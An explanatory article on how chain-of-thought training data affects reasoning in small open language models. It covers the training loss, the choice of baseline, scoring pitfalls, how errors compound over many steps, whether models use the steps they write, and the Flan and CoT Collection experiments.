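# Chain-of-thought training data and complex reasoning in small open language models

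## What step-by-step training data is and how its effect is measured

Chain-of-thought training data consists of example questions with replies that show the working before the answer. A "chain of thought" (CoT) is the series of intermediate steps that a language model writes before its final answer. Developers use this data to make models better at problems that take several steps, such as word problems, logic puzzles and competition mathematics. The largest models now handle many of these well. Small models, which people can run cheaply on their own hardware, are less reliable, and studies disagree about how much chain-of-thought data helps them.

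A language model reads and writes text in tokens, short pieces that may be a whole word, part of a word or a digit. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Those probabilities depend on the model's parameters, or weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A model's size is its number of parameters, so a 7B model has seven billion. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. The resulting base model is good at continuing a document but poor at doing what a user asks. Instruction tuning then trains it further on example requests paired with good replies, which turns it into an instruct model. Developers usually add chain-of-thought examples at this stage, either alone or mixed with other kinds of examples.

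An open model is one whose weights anyone can download and train further. "Small" commonly means up to about 14 billion parameters, but *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2025) and *Through the Valley* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2025) both set the limit at 3 billion.

### One problem in three forms

*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) includes this sample problem from its dataset, slightly reworded here: Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies in a week and shares them equally among 16 people. How many does each person get? A developer could turn this problem into a training example in three ways.

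| Form | Illustrative reply | Rough length |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | The answer is 6. | 6 tokens |
| Short trace | Four batches of 2 dozen make 4 × 2 = 8 dozen cookies. 8 dozen is 8 × 12 = 96 cookies. Shared among 16 people, that is 96 ÷ 16 = 6 each. The answer is 6. | 50 tokens |
| Long trace | Okay, so Beth bakes 4 batches of 2 dozen. Does that mean 2 dozen in each batch, or 2 dozen altogether? It reads as 2 dozen in each, so 24 cookies a batch, and 4 × 24 = 96. Wait, does anything else happen to the cookies before she shares them? No. 96 divided by 16: 16 × 5 = 80, 16 × 6 = 96, so 6. Let me check it another way. 8 dozen between 16 people is half a dozen each, and half a dozen is 6. Good. The answer is 6. | 140 tokens |

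The written steps in one example are a trace (many papers say "rationale"). Step-by-step data consists of examples with a trace followed by the answer, while answer-only data omits the trace. A short trace goes straight to the solution. A long trace also includes checks, backtracking from mistakes and attempts at second methods. Li and colleagues give an example of each for the sum of the odd divisors of 60. The short trace drops the factor of 2, lists 1, 3, 5 and 15, and adds them to get 24. The long one lists all twelve divisors, picks out the odd ones, gets 24, then derives 24 again from the prime factors and notes that the two results match.

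The lengths differ much more on harder problems. When Li and colleagues trained the same 3B model on each kind of trace, its replies averaged 576 tokens with short traces and 3,385 with long ones. Luo and colleagues, who trained on long traces from the Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, discarded any above 16,384 tokens, less than 1% of the data.

### What the training rewards

Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, a survey of this kind of training, give the standard objective. For one example it is:

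loss = − Σ log p(token | request, earlier tokens of the reply)

The sum runs over every token in the reply, and training adjusts the parameters to make it smaller. A token to which the model gave a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss (with natural logarithms), while a token at 0.99 adds 0.01. The tokens of the request normally add nothing, because the aim is to teach the model to write replies.

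With step-by-step data the sum splits in two:

loss = (sum over trace tokens) + (sum over answer tokens)

In the short-trace cookie example, 44 of the 50 tokens (88%) belong to the trace. In a 3,000-token reply that ends with the same six-token answer, the trace takes up 99.8%. The imbalance in the loss is even larger, because the answer is easy to predict once the steps are written out. If the model gives each trace token in the cookie example a probability of 0.7 and each answer token 0.99, the trace contributes about 15.7 to the loss and the answer 0.06, so the model learns almost entirely from the steps.

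The loss is a sum over tokens, so long replies also outweigh short ones when a developer mixes them. One 3,000-token trace adds as many terms to the loss as 500 six-token answers. Most of the training signal can therefore come from long traces even when only one example in a hundred has one.

The training signal is also uneven within a trace. *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (2026) measures the loss on each token for the open model Qwen3-8B and examines the 10% with the highest loss. Traces from DeepSeek-R1 had a lower density of key reasoning tokens and more repetitive branching than traces from OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Two datasets of equal length can therefore contain quite different amounts of useful material.

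Some researchers think the imbalance between trace and answer does harm. Shi, Kou and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Supervised Fine-Tuning*, train first on the whole reply and then on the answer tokens alone, with the trace kept as context. When they skipped the first stage, Qwen3-8B followed the required layout of reasoning then answer in only 59% of its replies to grade-school maths problems, compared with 99.8% when the loss covered the whole reply. So including the trace in the loss at least teaches the model to write traces in the expected form.

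Researchers disagree about whether this training teaches more than that. Yu and colleagues write that training on long reasoning makes a model learn real problem-solving structure, but the formula doesn't guarantee this, because it gives a wrong step in the training text as much weight as a right one. The survey cites studies on both sides.

### Prompting a model to reason and training it to

Developers can also get a model to write out steps without changing its parameters. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) compares two kinds of prompt that place eight solved questions before each new one, with either the answers alone or the working as well. Including the working more than doubled the scores of the largest GPT model and Google's 540B PaLM on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems.

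In control experiments, Wei and colleagues asked the model for a row of dots as long as the needed equation, to give it extra computation without words. This did about as well as ordinary prompting, and so did asking for the reasoning after the answer. The benefit of chain-of-thought prompting seems to have come from steps written out in language before the answer. The researchers also read 50 of the correct replies from a 137B model, and the reasoning was sound in all but two.

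With the models of 2022, chain-of-thought prompting improved scores only at around 100 billion parameters. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical steps and scored lower than with ordinary prompting. That threshold no longer applies, because a 7B model today has had far more mathematics in its training. But it gave researchers the motive to train small models directly on reasoning steps.

In *Large Language Models Are Reasoning Teachers*, Ho, Schmid and Yun (2022) had a 175B GPT-3 model solve questions step by step, threw away the solutions with wrong final answers, and trained much smaller models on the rest. On MultiArith, a test of arithmetic word problems, a 6.7B model scored 5% when only told to think step by step, 10% with worked examples in the prompt, 15% after training on answers alone, and 33% after training on the step-by-step solutions.

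When a model writes the traces, it is called the teacher, and the model that learns from them is the student. Teachers are now the usual source of traces because they are cheap and can write several different solutions to one question. But most pipelines check a trace only by comparing its final answer with the known one. Ho and colleagues point out that a trace with faulty reasoning can pass this filter, especially on multiple-choice questions.

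People wrote the earlier collections of reasoning traces. Cobbe and colleagues paid workers to write problems and explain their solutions, and estimated that under 2% of the problems contained serious errors. Wei and colleagues preferred prompting because human-written traces are expensive. A model can also write its own traces. Yu and colleagues describe methods that keep the model's correct attempts and have it rewrite its failed ones using the reference answer, so that the training text stays close to what the model would naturally write.

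### Four comparisons

"Step-by-step data improved the model" can mean at least four things, depending on what the improved model is up against.

The simplest baseline is the same model before the extra training. Luo and colleagues use it throughout, and it is the right one for somebody deciding whether to train at all. But it cannot isolate the effect of the steps, because any practice on mathematics questions may help a model with the subject, the language or the expected answer format.

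A developer assembling a general instruction set needs a different baseline, a model trained on the same instruction data without the step-by-step examples. Comparing the two models shows what those examples add to the rest of the data. The comparison works best when both models get the same amount of training, because otherwise the gain could come simply from training on more examples.

To separate the effect of the reasoning steps from the effect of practice on the questions, researchers train a second copy of the model on the same questions with only the final answers. The difference in performance between the two copies reflects both training on steps and writing them out at test time, since a model trained on bare answers also replies with bare answers.

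Finally, a study can compare one kind of trace with another. Li and colleagues subtract a model's score after training on short traces from its score after training on long ones, and find that the difference is positive for some model sizes and negative for others. This comparison shows which kind of trace to choose, but not whether either kind improved on the untuned model.

These baselines can give opposite verdicts on a single experiment. Ali and Hossain (2026), in *MathShikkha*, trained four models of 4B to 7B on 1,030 Bangla mathematics problems, once with answers alone and once with traces from GPT-5.4. They matched the data split, the loss and the scoring. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct the accuracies were:

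| Test | Untuned | Answer-only | Step-by-step | Steps minus untuned | Steps minus answer-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 291 questions from the training collection, held out | 37.1% | 49.5% | 47.4% | +10.3 | −2.1 |
| 432 questions from school textbooks | 68.8% | 46.5% | 66.7% | −2.1 | +20.1 |

On questions like the training ones, step-by-step training appears to help compared with no tuning, but not compared with answer-only training. On the textbook questions, it looks much better than answer-only training, mostly because answer-only training seriously hurt performance. The step-by-step model still answered nine fewer textbook questions correctly than it had before training, so reporting only the +20.1 would be accurate but very misleading.

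The two small differences in the table are also small enough to be due to chance. When Ali and Hossain repeated the training with another random seed, the deficit on the held-out questions grew from 2.1 to 11.0 points.

### How the scoring can change the result

A tester can ask a model for the answer immediately (direct mode) or have it write out steps first (step-by-step mode). Cobbe and colleagues (2021) found that a 6B model scored 20.6% on their word problems after training on full solutions, and 5.2% after training to give the answer immediately. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) reported that on much harder competition problems, models did worse when they wrote a solution first.

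The mode also changes the baseline score. Ali and Hossain tested the untuned Qwen model on the held-out questions, and it scored 5.8% when asked for the answer directly, 17.5% with worked examples in the prompt and 37.1% in the setting they used as their baseline. The gain from training on steps was 10.3 points over that baseline, but would be 41.6 points over the lowest score.

Some models can reply either with or without a reasoning trace. *Kakugo* (2026) trained a small IBM model on a mixture of both kinds of reply and attached a special instruction to the examples that had traces. The model learned to write out steps only when the instruction was present.

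Testers also have to cap the length of a reply. Li and colleagues and Luo and colleagues both set the cap at about 16,000 tokens. A reply that reaches the cap before stating an answer normally counts as wrong, so a low cap penalises models that learned from long traces. Even a high cap doesn't help a model that never stops, such as the small student model that Li and colleagues show repeating the same thoughts.

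The method of picking tokens can also affect the results. Li and colleagues use greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token. Luo and colleagues avoid it because it tends to make long-reasoning models repeat themselves. They instead sample tokens according to their probabilities and average over several replies. Greedy decoding could therefore explain part of the poor results of long traces in small models, although Luo and colleagues also find losses without it.

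A point is one percentage point of accuracy, so a rise from 40% to 44% is a gain of 4 points, or 10% in relative terms. Papers often report "10%" without specifying whether the gain is relative or in points. Hendrycks and colleagues reported that training on solutions raised accuracy by 10% in relative terms. Their models scored between 3.0% and 6.9%, so the gain was well under one point.

Shi and colleagues mix relative gains and percentage-point gains in one column. For Qwen3-8B, the score rises from 0.767 to 0.844, and they report the relative gain, +10.05%. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, it rises from 0.347 to 0.388, and they report the difference in points as +4.12%, although the relative gain is nearly 12%. Across their five models, the average gain is 3.8 points. The score is 70% accuracy and 30% correct layout, but in the abstract they report an accuracy improvement above 5%.

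### The tests

Five tests recur in this research.

- GSM8K is the dataset of Cobbe and colleagues: 8,500 grade-school word problems that take two to eight steps, of which about 1,000 are for testing.
- MATH, from Hendrycks and colleagues, has 12,500 competition problems with full solutions, 5,000 of them for testing. Many studies use a 500-problem subset called MATH500.
- AIME is an American invitational competition for strong high-school students. Hendrycks and colleagues put its problems at the top of their five difficulty levels.
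- BIG-Bench Hard covers reasoning beyond mathematics. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), it has 6,511 questions in 23 tasks, which its makers chose because no model then beat the average human rater.
- MMLU, introduced in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020), asks multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. It leans on knowledge more than on working, which makes it useful for spotting what a model has lost.

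Scores on BIG-Bench Hard need careful interpretation. Eight of its tasks have only two possible answers and five more have at most five, so guessing already earns a fair score (Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025, *BIG-Bench Extra Hard*). The best models had passed 90% by early 2025, but small models still have room to improve.

AIME has the opposite problem, since a year's competition has only 30 questions and each is worth 3.3 points. Li and colleagues average five tests with equal weight, so one AIME question shifts their overall score by two thirds of a point. That is more than the 0.6-point gap they report between short and long traces for Llama-3.2-3B.

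## What writing out the steps lets a small model do

A language model does a fixed amount of computation for each token it writes, however hard that token is to predict. To answer the cookie problem directly, it has to get from four batches of two dozen cookies and 16 people to 6 with the computation for a single token. A trace spreads the work over many tokens. After "4 × 2 =" the model only has to produce 8, and after "8 × 12 =" only 96. It can read each result in the text when it predicts the next one, so by the last step only 96 ÷ 16 is left. The small predictions are also more familiar than the large one, because pretraining text contains "4 × 2 = 8" many times and this particular cookie problem hardly ever.

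Xin (2026), in *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?*, tested how well models solve problems without writing out the steps. Each problem puts the letters A to D in four numbered boxes and lists between 2 and 24 swaps ("swap 1 and 2"), and the model has to give the final arrangement. There are 24 possible arrangements, so random guessing scores 4.2%. Xin gave 1,800 of these problems to 25 open models with up to 14B parameters, once asking for only the answer and once asking for the full arrangement after every swap.

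When asked for the answer alone, even the 14B models did no better than guessing once a problem had four or more swaps. The 12 models that Xin counts as capable averaged 4.1%. To count as capable, a model had to track the letters correctly up to a chosen point in at least half of its written chains. Larger models did better only on two-swap problems, where the instruct versions of Qwen3 went from 9% at 0.6B to 58% at 14B. When it wrote out the steps, Qwen3-14B solved nearly every problem, including 99.7% of those with 24 swaps. Most of the other capable models also stayed far above chance at that length, although the base version of Qwen3-1.7B (3%) and Llama-3.2-3B (1%) did not.

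### How much the steps add on ordinary tests

Most real questions depend less on written steps than box swaps do, and a model can sometimes answer them immediately. The usual measure of what the steps add is a model's accuracy in step-by-step mode minus its accuracy in direct mode. This works only if the model answers directly in direct mode, and many models don't.

In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) reviewed 20 published comparisons and found that 16 did nothing to stop the model from writing out its working in the direct-answer condition. They then tested 29 open models of up to 35B parameters with two kinds of direct answer. For the requested answer, the prompt told the model to give only its final answer. For the forced answer, the researchers wrote the opening of the answer into the model's reply and cut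 the reply off after 16 tokens, which left no room for working.

On both GSM8K and MATH-500, 43% of the requested answers ran past 16 tokens. The share for individual models ranged from 0% to 100% on GSM8K. In a sample of these long answers, about two thirds contained real reasoning. On MATH-500 the long answers were right 38.0% of the time, compared with 17.7% for forced answers to the same questions and 46.9% with step-by-step prompting. Even when the prompt forbade any working "under any circumstances", the models gave long answers a third of the time.

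The choice of baseline can greatly change the measured gain from step-by-step prompting. Ariel and colleagues tested Qwen4-Max, Alibaba's commercial flagship, on MATH-500 with its reasoning mode switched off. Its score with step-by-step prompting was 2.7 points higher than with requested answers and 16.0 points higher than with forced answers. In about one in five pairs of open models, switching the baseline reversed which model gained more.

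The choice of baseline affects whether the old claim that large models gain more from reasoning than small ones holds up. Ariel and colleagues retested it on eight series of models, each made up of different-sized models from one developer. On MATH-500, the gain rose with size in seven series when the baseline was requested answers, but in only four when it was forced answers. On BIG-Bench Hard, the gain rose with size in six series with requested answers and in all eight with forced answers. On GSM8K, the claim held in about half the series at best. Wei and colleagues had found that writing out steps hurt the smallest models, but this mostly did not replicate. On any one test and baseline, the smallest model lost accuracy in at most three of the eight series.

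The Qwen3 models show how a gain can shrink with size even while every model improves:

| Model | GSM8K, forced answer | GSM8K, step by step | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 25.9% | 94.0% | 68.1 points |
| Qwen3-14B | 36.1% | 94.8% | 58.7 points |
| Qwen3-32B | 40.3% | 94.1% | 53.8 points |

All three models come close to the maximum score when they write out the steps, but the smallest scores lowest without them, so it gains the most on this test. On a harder test, where small models score far below the maximum even with the steps, larger models can easily gain more. A claim that reasoning helps large or small models more therefore means little unless it specifies the test and the baseline.

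Forcing an answer by beginning the model's reply also causes problems. One 35B Qwen model rarely wrote out steps when asked for only the answer, yet its MATH-500 accuracy rose from 36.2% to 50.7% when the researchers began its reply, so the opening itself changed how it answered. Neither asking for the answer alone nor forcing it cleanly isolates the effect of the steps. The box-swap result is more reliable on this point, because the capable models would have scored well above 4% if they had written out steps when Xin asked for the answer alone.

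The same problem affects studies of training. If an untuned model already writes out its steps, step-by-step data has less to add, so the model will appear to gain less from training than one that answers briefly.

### How errors compound

Every written step is also a new opportunity to go wrong. Suppose each step fails with probability ε, the steps fail independently of one another, and the final answer is right only if all N steps are right. Then, as *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) sets out:

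accuracy = (1 − ε)^N ≤ e^(−εN)

Accuracy falls exponentially with the number of steps:

| Reliability of each step | 10 steps | 40 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 1.5% |
| 95% | 60% | 13% |
| 97% | 74% | 30% |
| 99% | 90% | 67% |

A model that looks nearly perfect on single steps can thus fail most 40-step problems. If a model with 97% reliability per step notices and repairs half of its errors, its effective reliability rises to 98.5%, and its accuracy over 40 steps rises from about 30% to about 55%. This is the argument for training on long traces with checks and backtracking, provided that a small model can learn to catch its errors and doesn't just imitate checking.

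Box swaps come close to meeting the assumption that every step is needed, because one misplaced letter normally ruins the final arrangement. So the formula can run backwards, from Xin's accuracy on 24 swaps to the reliability per swap that would produce it:

| Instruct model | Accuracy on 24 swaps, with steps | Implied reliability per swap |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42.0% | 96.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 30.0% | 95.1% |
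| Qwen3-1.7B | 44.7% | 96.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 85.0% | 99.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 69.3% | 98.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 99.7% | 99.99% |

A difference of five points of reliability per step produces the whole range from 30% to nearly 100%. Qwen3-8B does worse than the smaller Qwen3-4B, but compression may fully explain this. Xin ran the models that were too big for a 16 GB graphics card in a compressed 4-bit form, and the same compression lowered Qwen3-4B's score from 85.0% to 67.7%. By the formula, it lowered that model's reliability by less than one point per swap.

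These assumptions fail on less tidy tasks. Many traces contain steps that the answer doesn't depend on. The long cookie trace, for example, computes the answer twice, so an error in the second calculation need not make the answer wrong. Errors also tend to cluster, because a model that misreads the question will get many steps wrong in the same reply. For a given average error rate, clustering leaves more replies free of errors than the formula predicts.

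Errors can also become more frequent as a trace gets longer, and then the formula is too optimistic. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, studied puzzles in which a model must find a sequence of operations that turns one state into another. OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 78% of puzzles that needed 10 operations and 34% of those that needed 30. They model the error rate as a starting rate plus an amount that grows with each step:

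ε(d) = ε₀ + γ·d/L

Here d is the position in the chain, and γ/L is the rise in the error rate per step. With the paper's values for GPT-4o, the error rate starts at about 2% and rises by 0.1 percentage points per step. The chance of a chain with no errors falls to one half after 22 steps, compared with 34 if the error rate stayed at 2%.

Guo and colleagues estimated these rates from the overall fall in accuracy instead of counting errors step by step, so the curve fits partly by construction. They did find that a mistake at one step makes a mistake at the next more likely. When they tuned a model on traces of the ideal length, accuracy on these puzzles rose by only 0.9 points. They take this as a sign that the model's architecture sets the limit. They don't extend the claim to problems like those in GSM8K, which need few enough steps that writing them out still helps.

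### Whether the model uses the steps it wrote

A trace only helps if later tokens depend on it, and a model could write plausible steps but reach its answer some other way. Xin tested for this dependence by prompting the model with the start of a solution in which one arrangement was wrong but still possible, and having it continue from there.

For example, a problem might start with A, B, C, D in boxes 1 to 4. After "swap 1 and 2" the boxes should read B, A, C, D, but the edited chain reads C, A, B, D. If the next instruction is "swap 3 and 4", a model that works from the written line will continue with C, A, D, B, while one that tracks the letters from the start instead will write B, A, D, C. Because the correct continuation of each version is known, Xin could classify every reply as following the edit, returning to the true path, or making some other error.

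The share of edits that models followed rose steeply with model size and then levelled off. Qwen3 followed 16% to 18% of edits at 0.6B and 97% to 100% at 14B, with the midpoint of the fitted curve near 1B. Gemma 3 followed 27% at 1B, 85% at 4B and 98% at 12B. Llama 3 followed 7% at 1B, 29% at 3B and 73% at 8B. No model returned to the true path more than 6% of the time.

A low rate of following edits is ambiguous in a tiny model, though. Instruct Qwen3-0.6B repaired just 3% of the edited chains, and most of the rest ended in an unrelated wrong arrangement or no readable answer. It mostly couldn't perform the next swap. Across the 25 models, the rate of following an edit correlated at 0.99 with the accuracy of a model's own steps, and models of quite different sizes but similar accuracy behaved alike. For example, Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma 3 4B both followed 85% of edits.

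To separate the two explanations, Xin looked only at problems where the model's own unedited chain had been correct up to that point. On these problems, the instruct Qwen3-0.6B followed 44% of edits, Qwen3-1.7B 86% and Qwen3-14B over 99%. So the smallest models depend less consistently on their written steps even when they can write correct ones, and a correct trace therefore helps them less than it helps a larger model.

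Instruction tuning made a visible difference at only one size, 1.7B. Base Qwen3-1.7B tracked the letters correctly in 53% of its chains and followed 38% of the edits, while the instruct version tracked them correctly in 93% and followed 85%. From 4B upwards, the base models could already do the task and tuning changed little. Xin's comparison doesn't show which part of Qwen's tuning data was responsible.

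The test covers one artificial task and one kind of edit, with Qwen3's long-reasoning mode switched off. It also makes errors unusually hard to repair, because a model that doesn't rely on the written line has to redo every earlier swap internally. In a word problem, the original numbers are still in the question, so a capable model can notice that a step contradicts them. Xin cites work on 13 models in which larger ones lost much less accuracy after researchers planted errors in mathematical solutions. Small models may well be worse than larger ones both at relying on good steps and at recovering from bad ones.

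### The first step

If small models rarely recover, a wrong start should be especially costly. Jain, Miller and colleagues (2023), in *First-Step Advantage*, found this in the small models of that period. A larger model wrote the first step of each solution, limited to a single equation, and the small model carried on from there. These are the scores on GSM8K when GPT-4 wrote the first step:

| Model | On its own | With GPT-4's first step |
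|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 7.5% | 17.8% |
| Phi-3-mini (3.8B) | 77.0% | 80.3% |
| LLaMA2-7B | 10.5% | 23.3% |
| OLMo-7B | 13.6% | 37.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 40.3% | 49.5% |
| Gemma-7B | 46.6% | 63.5% |

Jain and colleagues checked 1,000 of the supplied steps and found only one that matched the final answer, so the larger model wasn't simply giving the solution away. But part of the gain must come from having one fewer step to get wrong. If every problem takes four steps and a model is equally likely to err at each, Gemma-7B's 46.6% implies that it gets each step right about 83% of the time, and supplying the first step should raise its score to about 56%. It reached 63.5%, which suggests that the first step was harder than the others. For OLMo-7B the same calculation predicts 22%, far below the actual 37.9%. Mistral-7B scored almost exactly what the calculation predicts, so it shows no sign of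 a special weakness at the first step.

In one of their examples, the model makes an early mistake. The problem asks about half a dozen plates at $6,000 each, and the model multiplies 6,000 by 0.5 instead of 6. A few lines later it correctly uses 12 cups to the dozen, but it never goes back to fix the plates.

They also tried to get the small models to start better without help, using prompts whose worked examples begin by asking what to find first. On GSM8K, OLMo-7B gained 5.8 points and LLaMA2-7B gained 4.6, but the stronger Llama-3-8B gained only one. A 1B model went from 3% to 3.5%, which is no real change. Prompting can draw out a skill that a model has, but the 1B model had too little of it.

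The first reasoning step still seems to matter in newer reasoning models, even though they are supposed to revise their opening ideas. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) took a 7B Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces and compared the answer it would give after its first reasoning step with its final answer. The final answer was much more likely to be right when the first step already pointed to the right one, and recovering from a wrong first step was hardest on difficult problems. The model wrote about as many further tokens after a right first step as after a wrong one, so much of its later reasoning was spent on problems it had already solved.

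### What traces of limited length can teach

A model may have to continue for longer than any trace it saw in training. Whether it can do so depends on whether it has learned a rule for taking the next step. Takanami and Pehlevan (2026), in *How Does Chain-of-Thought Supervision Teach Models to Reason?*, analyse this question mathematically, using a system much simpler than a language model.

The problem is to estimate D unknown numbers from L noisy examples. The teacher uses gradient descent, starting with an estimate of zero for every unknown and repeatedly adjusting the estimates to reduce the error on the examples. A trace consists of K such adjustments. The student is a single attention layer, the component that language models use to combine information from different parts of a text. Only one of its matrices is trained. It learns to predict the next estimates from the examples and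 the current estimates. At test time, it runs on its own output for as many steps as required.

The matrix has D² entries. Each teacher step after the first gives D constraints on them (the first gives none, because the estimate starts at zero). With M training problems, the student can therefore recover the teacher's rule once M × (K − 1) is greater than D. For D = 100 unknowns, that takes more than 25 problems with 5-step traces, or more than 10 with 11-step traces. Past this threshold, the student matches the teacher for any number of steps, including well beyond the K steps it saw in training.

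This holds when each problem has more examples than unknowns. With fewer, a problem reveals only part of the rule, and the student needs proportionally more training steps. With half as many examples as unknowns, it needs twice as many steps. Takanami and Pehlevan compare this to learning to sort from lists without duplicates, which can't show whether the rule is to sort the list or to remove duplicates and then sort.

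Below the threshold, errors in long reasoning can accumulate or amplify. They accumulate when each step adds the same uncorrected error, so the squared total error grows with the square of the number of steps. They amplify when each step multiplies the existing error. With a multiplier of 1.1, an error is about 117 times as large after 50 steps.

On problems with few examples, as the amount of training data grows, the student passes from accumulation to amplification, then to a bounded error, and finally to the teacher's exact rule. Adding step-by-step data can therefore make long reasoning worse before it makes it better. At the intermediate stage, the student has learned to build on its current estimate but updates it incorrectly. Takanami and Pehlevan note that other researchers saw a similar dip and recovery when training language models on long traces.

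When examples outnumber unknowns, the paper derives the results exactly, in the limit where D, L and M all grow large together. For fewer examples, its analysis of the failure regimes relies on the cavity method, a technique from statistical physics that drops terms expected to vanish at large sizes. Simulations agree with the predictions. The same worsening and recovery appeared in complete attention layers trained without fixing most of the weights, including the softmax kind that language models use, although accumulation and amplification were harder to tell apart there.

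The setting analyzed here is far from that of a real small model. The teacher never makes a mistake, every step applies the same rule, and the student sees only the latest estimate instead of the whole trace. The analysis also doesn't vary the size of the model. The counting argument probably does carry over, since a step in a training trace is useful only when it rules out some wrong way of continuing. A longer trace can make up for having fewer problems if its steps are varied, but steps that repeat what earlier ones showed add very little.

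## Adding step-by-step examples to a general instruction set

A general assistant usually learns from a mixture of translation, summarising, question answering, chat and code examples. A developer can add step-by-step solutions to that mixture or train on them in a later run. In 2023, three groups compared models of 3B to 11B parameters trained with and without these solutions. Models of that size were much weaker at reasoning then than they are now.

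### Removing the traces from a large mixture

Google's Flan 2022 collection holds about 15 million examples from 1,836 tasks, and only nine of those tasks include worked solutions. Longpre, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *The Flan Collection*, trained the 3B model T5-XL on the whole mixture. They then retrained it four times, each time leaving out one of these ingredients:

- the step-by-step tasks
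- "inverted" examples, which give the model an answer and ask for the question
- the tuned weights that set how often each source appears
- prompts that contain a few solved examples.

They tested each model on BIG-Bench Hard, on MMLU and on a set of five reasoning tests that includes GSM8K. These are the scores when the test prompt had no solved examples:

| Training data | Five reasoning tests, with steps | BIG-Bench Hard, direct | BIG-Bench Hard, with steps | MMLU |
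|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full mixture | 35.8 | 26.2 | 33.9 | 50.3 |
| Without step-by-step tasks | 28.8 | 18.2 | 18.2 | 47.5 |
| Without inverted examples | 32.2 | 18.4 | 15.7 | 41.7 |
| Without tuned weights | 32.3 | 15.1 | 13.8 | 45.4 |
| Without solved examples in prompts | 38.9 | 27.6 | 18.6 | 47.3 |
| Flan 2021, an older collection | 24.6 | 28.1 | 26.0 | 41.4 |

Without the step-by-step tasks, the step-by-step score on BIG-Bench Hard fell by 15.7 points, almost half. The MMLU score fell by 2.8 points, although MMLU mostly tests knowledge. Both losses were larger when the test prompt contained solved examples, with scores falling from 35.2 to 12.0 on BIG-Bench Hard with steps and from 52.4 to 46.9 on MMLU.

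This is weaker evidence for the traces than it looks, because removing any of the other three ingredients lowered the step-by-step score on BIG-Bench Hard about as much. Some of the inverted examples came from the step-by-step tasks, so removing them also removed some reasoning text, but that doesn't explain the other two drops. This 3B model's step-by-step score fell sharply with almost any change to the recipe.

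The low scores are also worse than random guessing, which would score at least 22% because many of the tasks offer only a few possible answers. A model scoring 18.2% or 12.0% must often be giving no valid answer. A good part of the 15.7 points therefore probably came from learning to finish a chain of steps with an answer in the expected form.

After training on the older Flan 2021 collection, which has no chain-of-thought prompts, the same 3B model scored 26.0% when answering step by step. Training on the full mixture gave a score 7.9 points higher. Training on the mixture with its chain-of-thought traces removed gave a worse result than training on Flan 2021.

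The result is clearer on the five reasoning tests, where removing the traces lowered the score by 7.0 points, more than any other removal. In a separate experiment, Longpre and colleagues gave all six of their data sources equal weight and left out one at a time. Without the step-by-step source, the reasoning score fell from 41.4 to 29.1, while leaving out any other source changed it by less than three points. The MMLU score fell by only 0.5 points in this experiment, so the loss on knowledge questions may depend on the rest of the recipe.

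### How large the share needs to be

*The CoT Collection* (Kim, Joo and colleagues, 2023) attributes the weak step-by-step results of small Flan models to an imbalance in Flan's training data, which has nine tasks with traces and 1,827 without.

Flan's tuned weights give the three main groups of sources 46%, 28% and 25% of the mixture, which leaves about 1% for the step-by-step tasks, or up to 2.5% allowing for rounding. With equal weights, those tasks would make up about a sixth. The reasoning score was 41.4 with equal weights and 40.1 with tuned ones. So if the tuned mixture used the published shares, cutting the step-by-step tasks from about a sixth of the mixture to 2.5% or less lowered the score by 1.3 points. Removing them lowered it by 12.3 points.

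In the main ablation, however, dropping the tuned weights lowered the reasoning score from 35.8 to 32.3, so the two experiments don't settle what share of traces is best. Both suggest that having some traces matters more than having many, at least for the short traces and fairly easy tests of the time.

Step-by-step examples that make up 1% of a training set supply a larger share of its reply tokens. With the lengths from the cookie problem, one short trace in a hundred examples supplies about 8% of the reply tokens. Many Flan tasks have longer replies, which would lower the figure.

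### Adding 1.84 million traces to a tuned model

To test their explanation, Kim and colleagues had Codex, an OpenAI model, write 1.84 million new traces for existing questions and answers from 1,060 Flan tasks. They then trained the 3B and 11B versions of Flan-T5 on these traces. Flan-T5 is a version of T5 that had already learned from the Flan mixture, and the new data contained only step-by-step examples, so this experiment added traces after general training instead of mixing them in.

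Kim and colleagues gave Codex the correct answer before it wrote each explanation. They found this crucial for quality, probably because Codex then only had to explain the answer, not find it. Codex still wrote poor explanations for some tasks, such as arithmetic, so they filtered the output. They also left out sentiment analysis, sentence completion and a few other kinds of task for which its explanations were short and uninformative.

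These are their results on BIG-Bench Hard, over 27 datasets:

| Model | With steps | Direct | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 3B | 34.06 | 37.14 | 35.60 |
| The same after training on traces | 38.40 | 36.18 | 37.29 |
| Flan-T5 11B | 38.57 | 40.99 | 39.78 |
| The same after training on traces | 42.20 | 42.56 | 42.38 |

The size of the gain depends on which columns one subtracts:

| Measure | Gain at 3B | Gain at 11B |
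|---|---|---|
| With steps, before and after | 4.34 | 3.63 |
| Average of both modes, before and after | 1.69 | 2.60 |
| Better mode before, better mode after | 1.26 | 1.57 |

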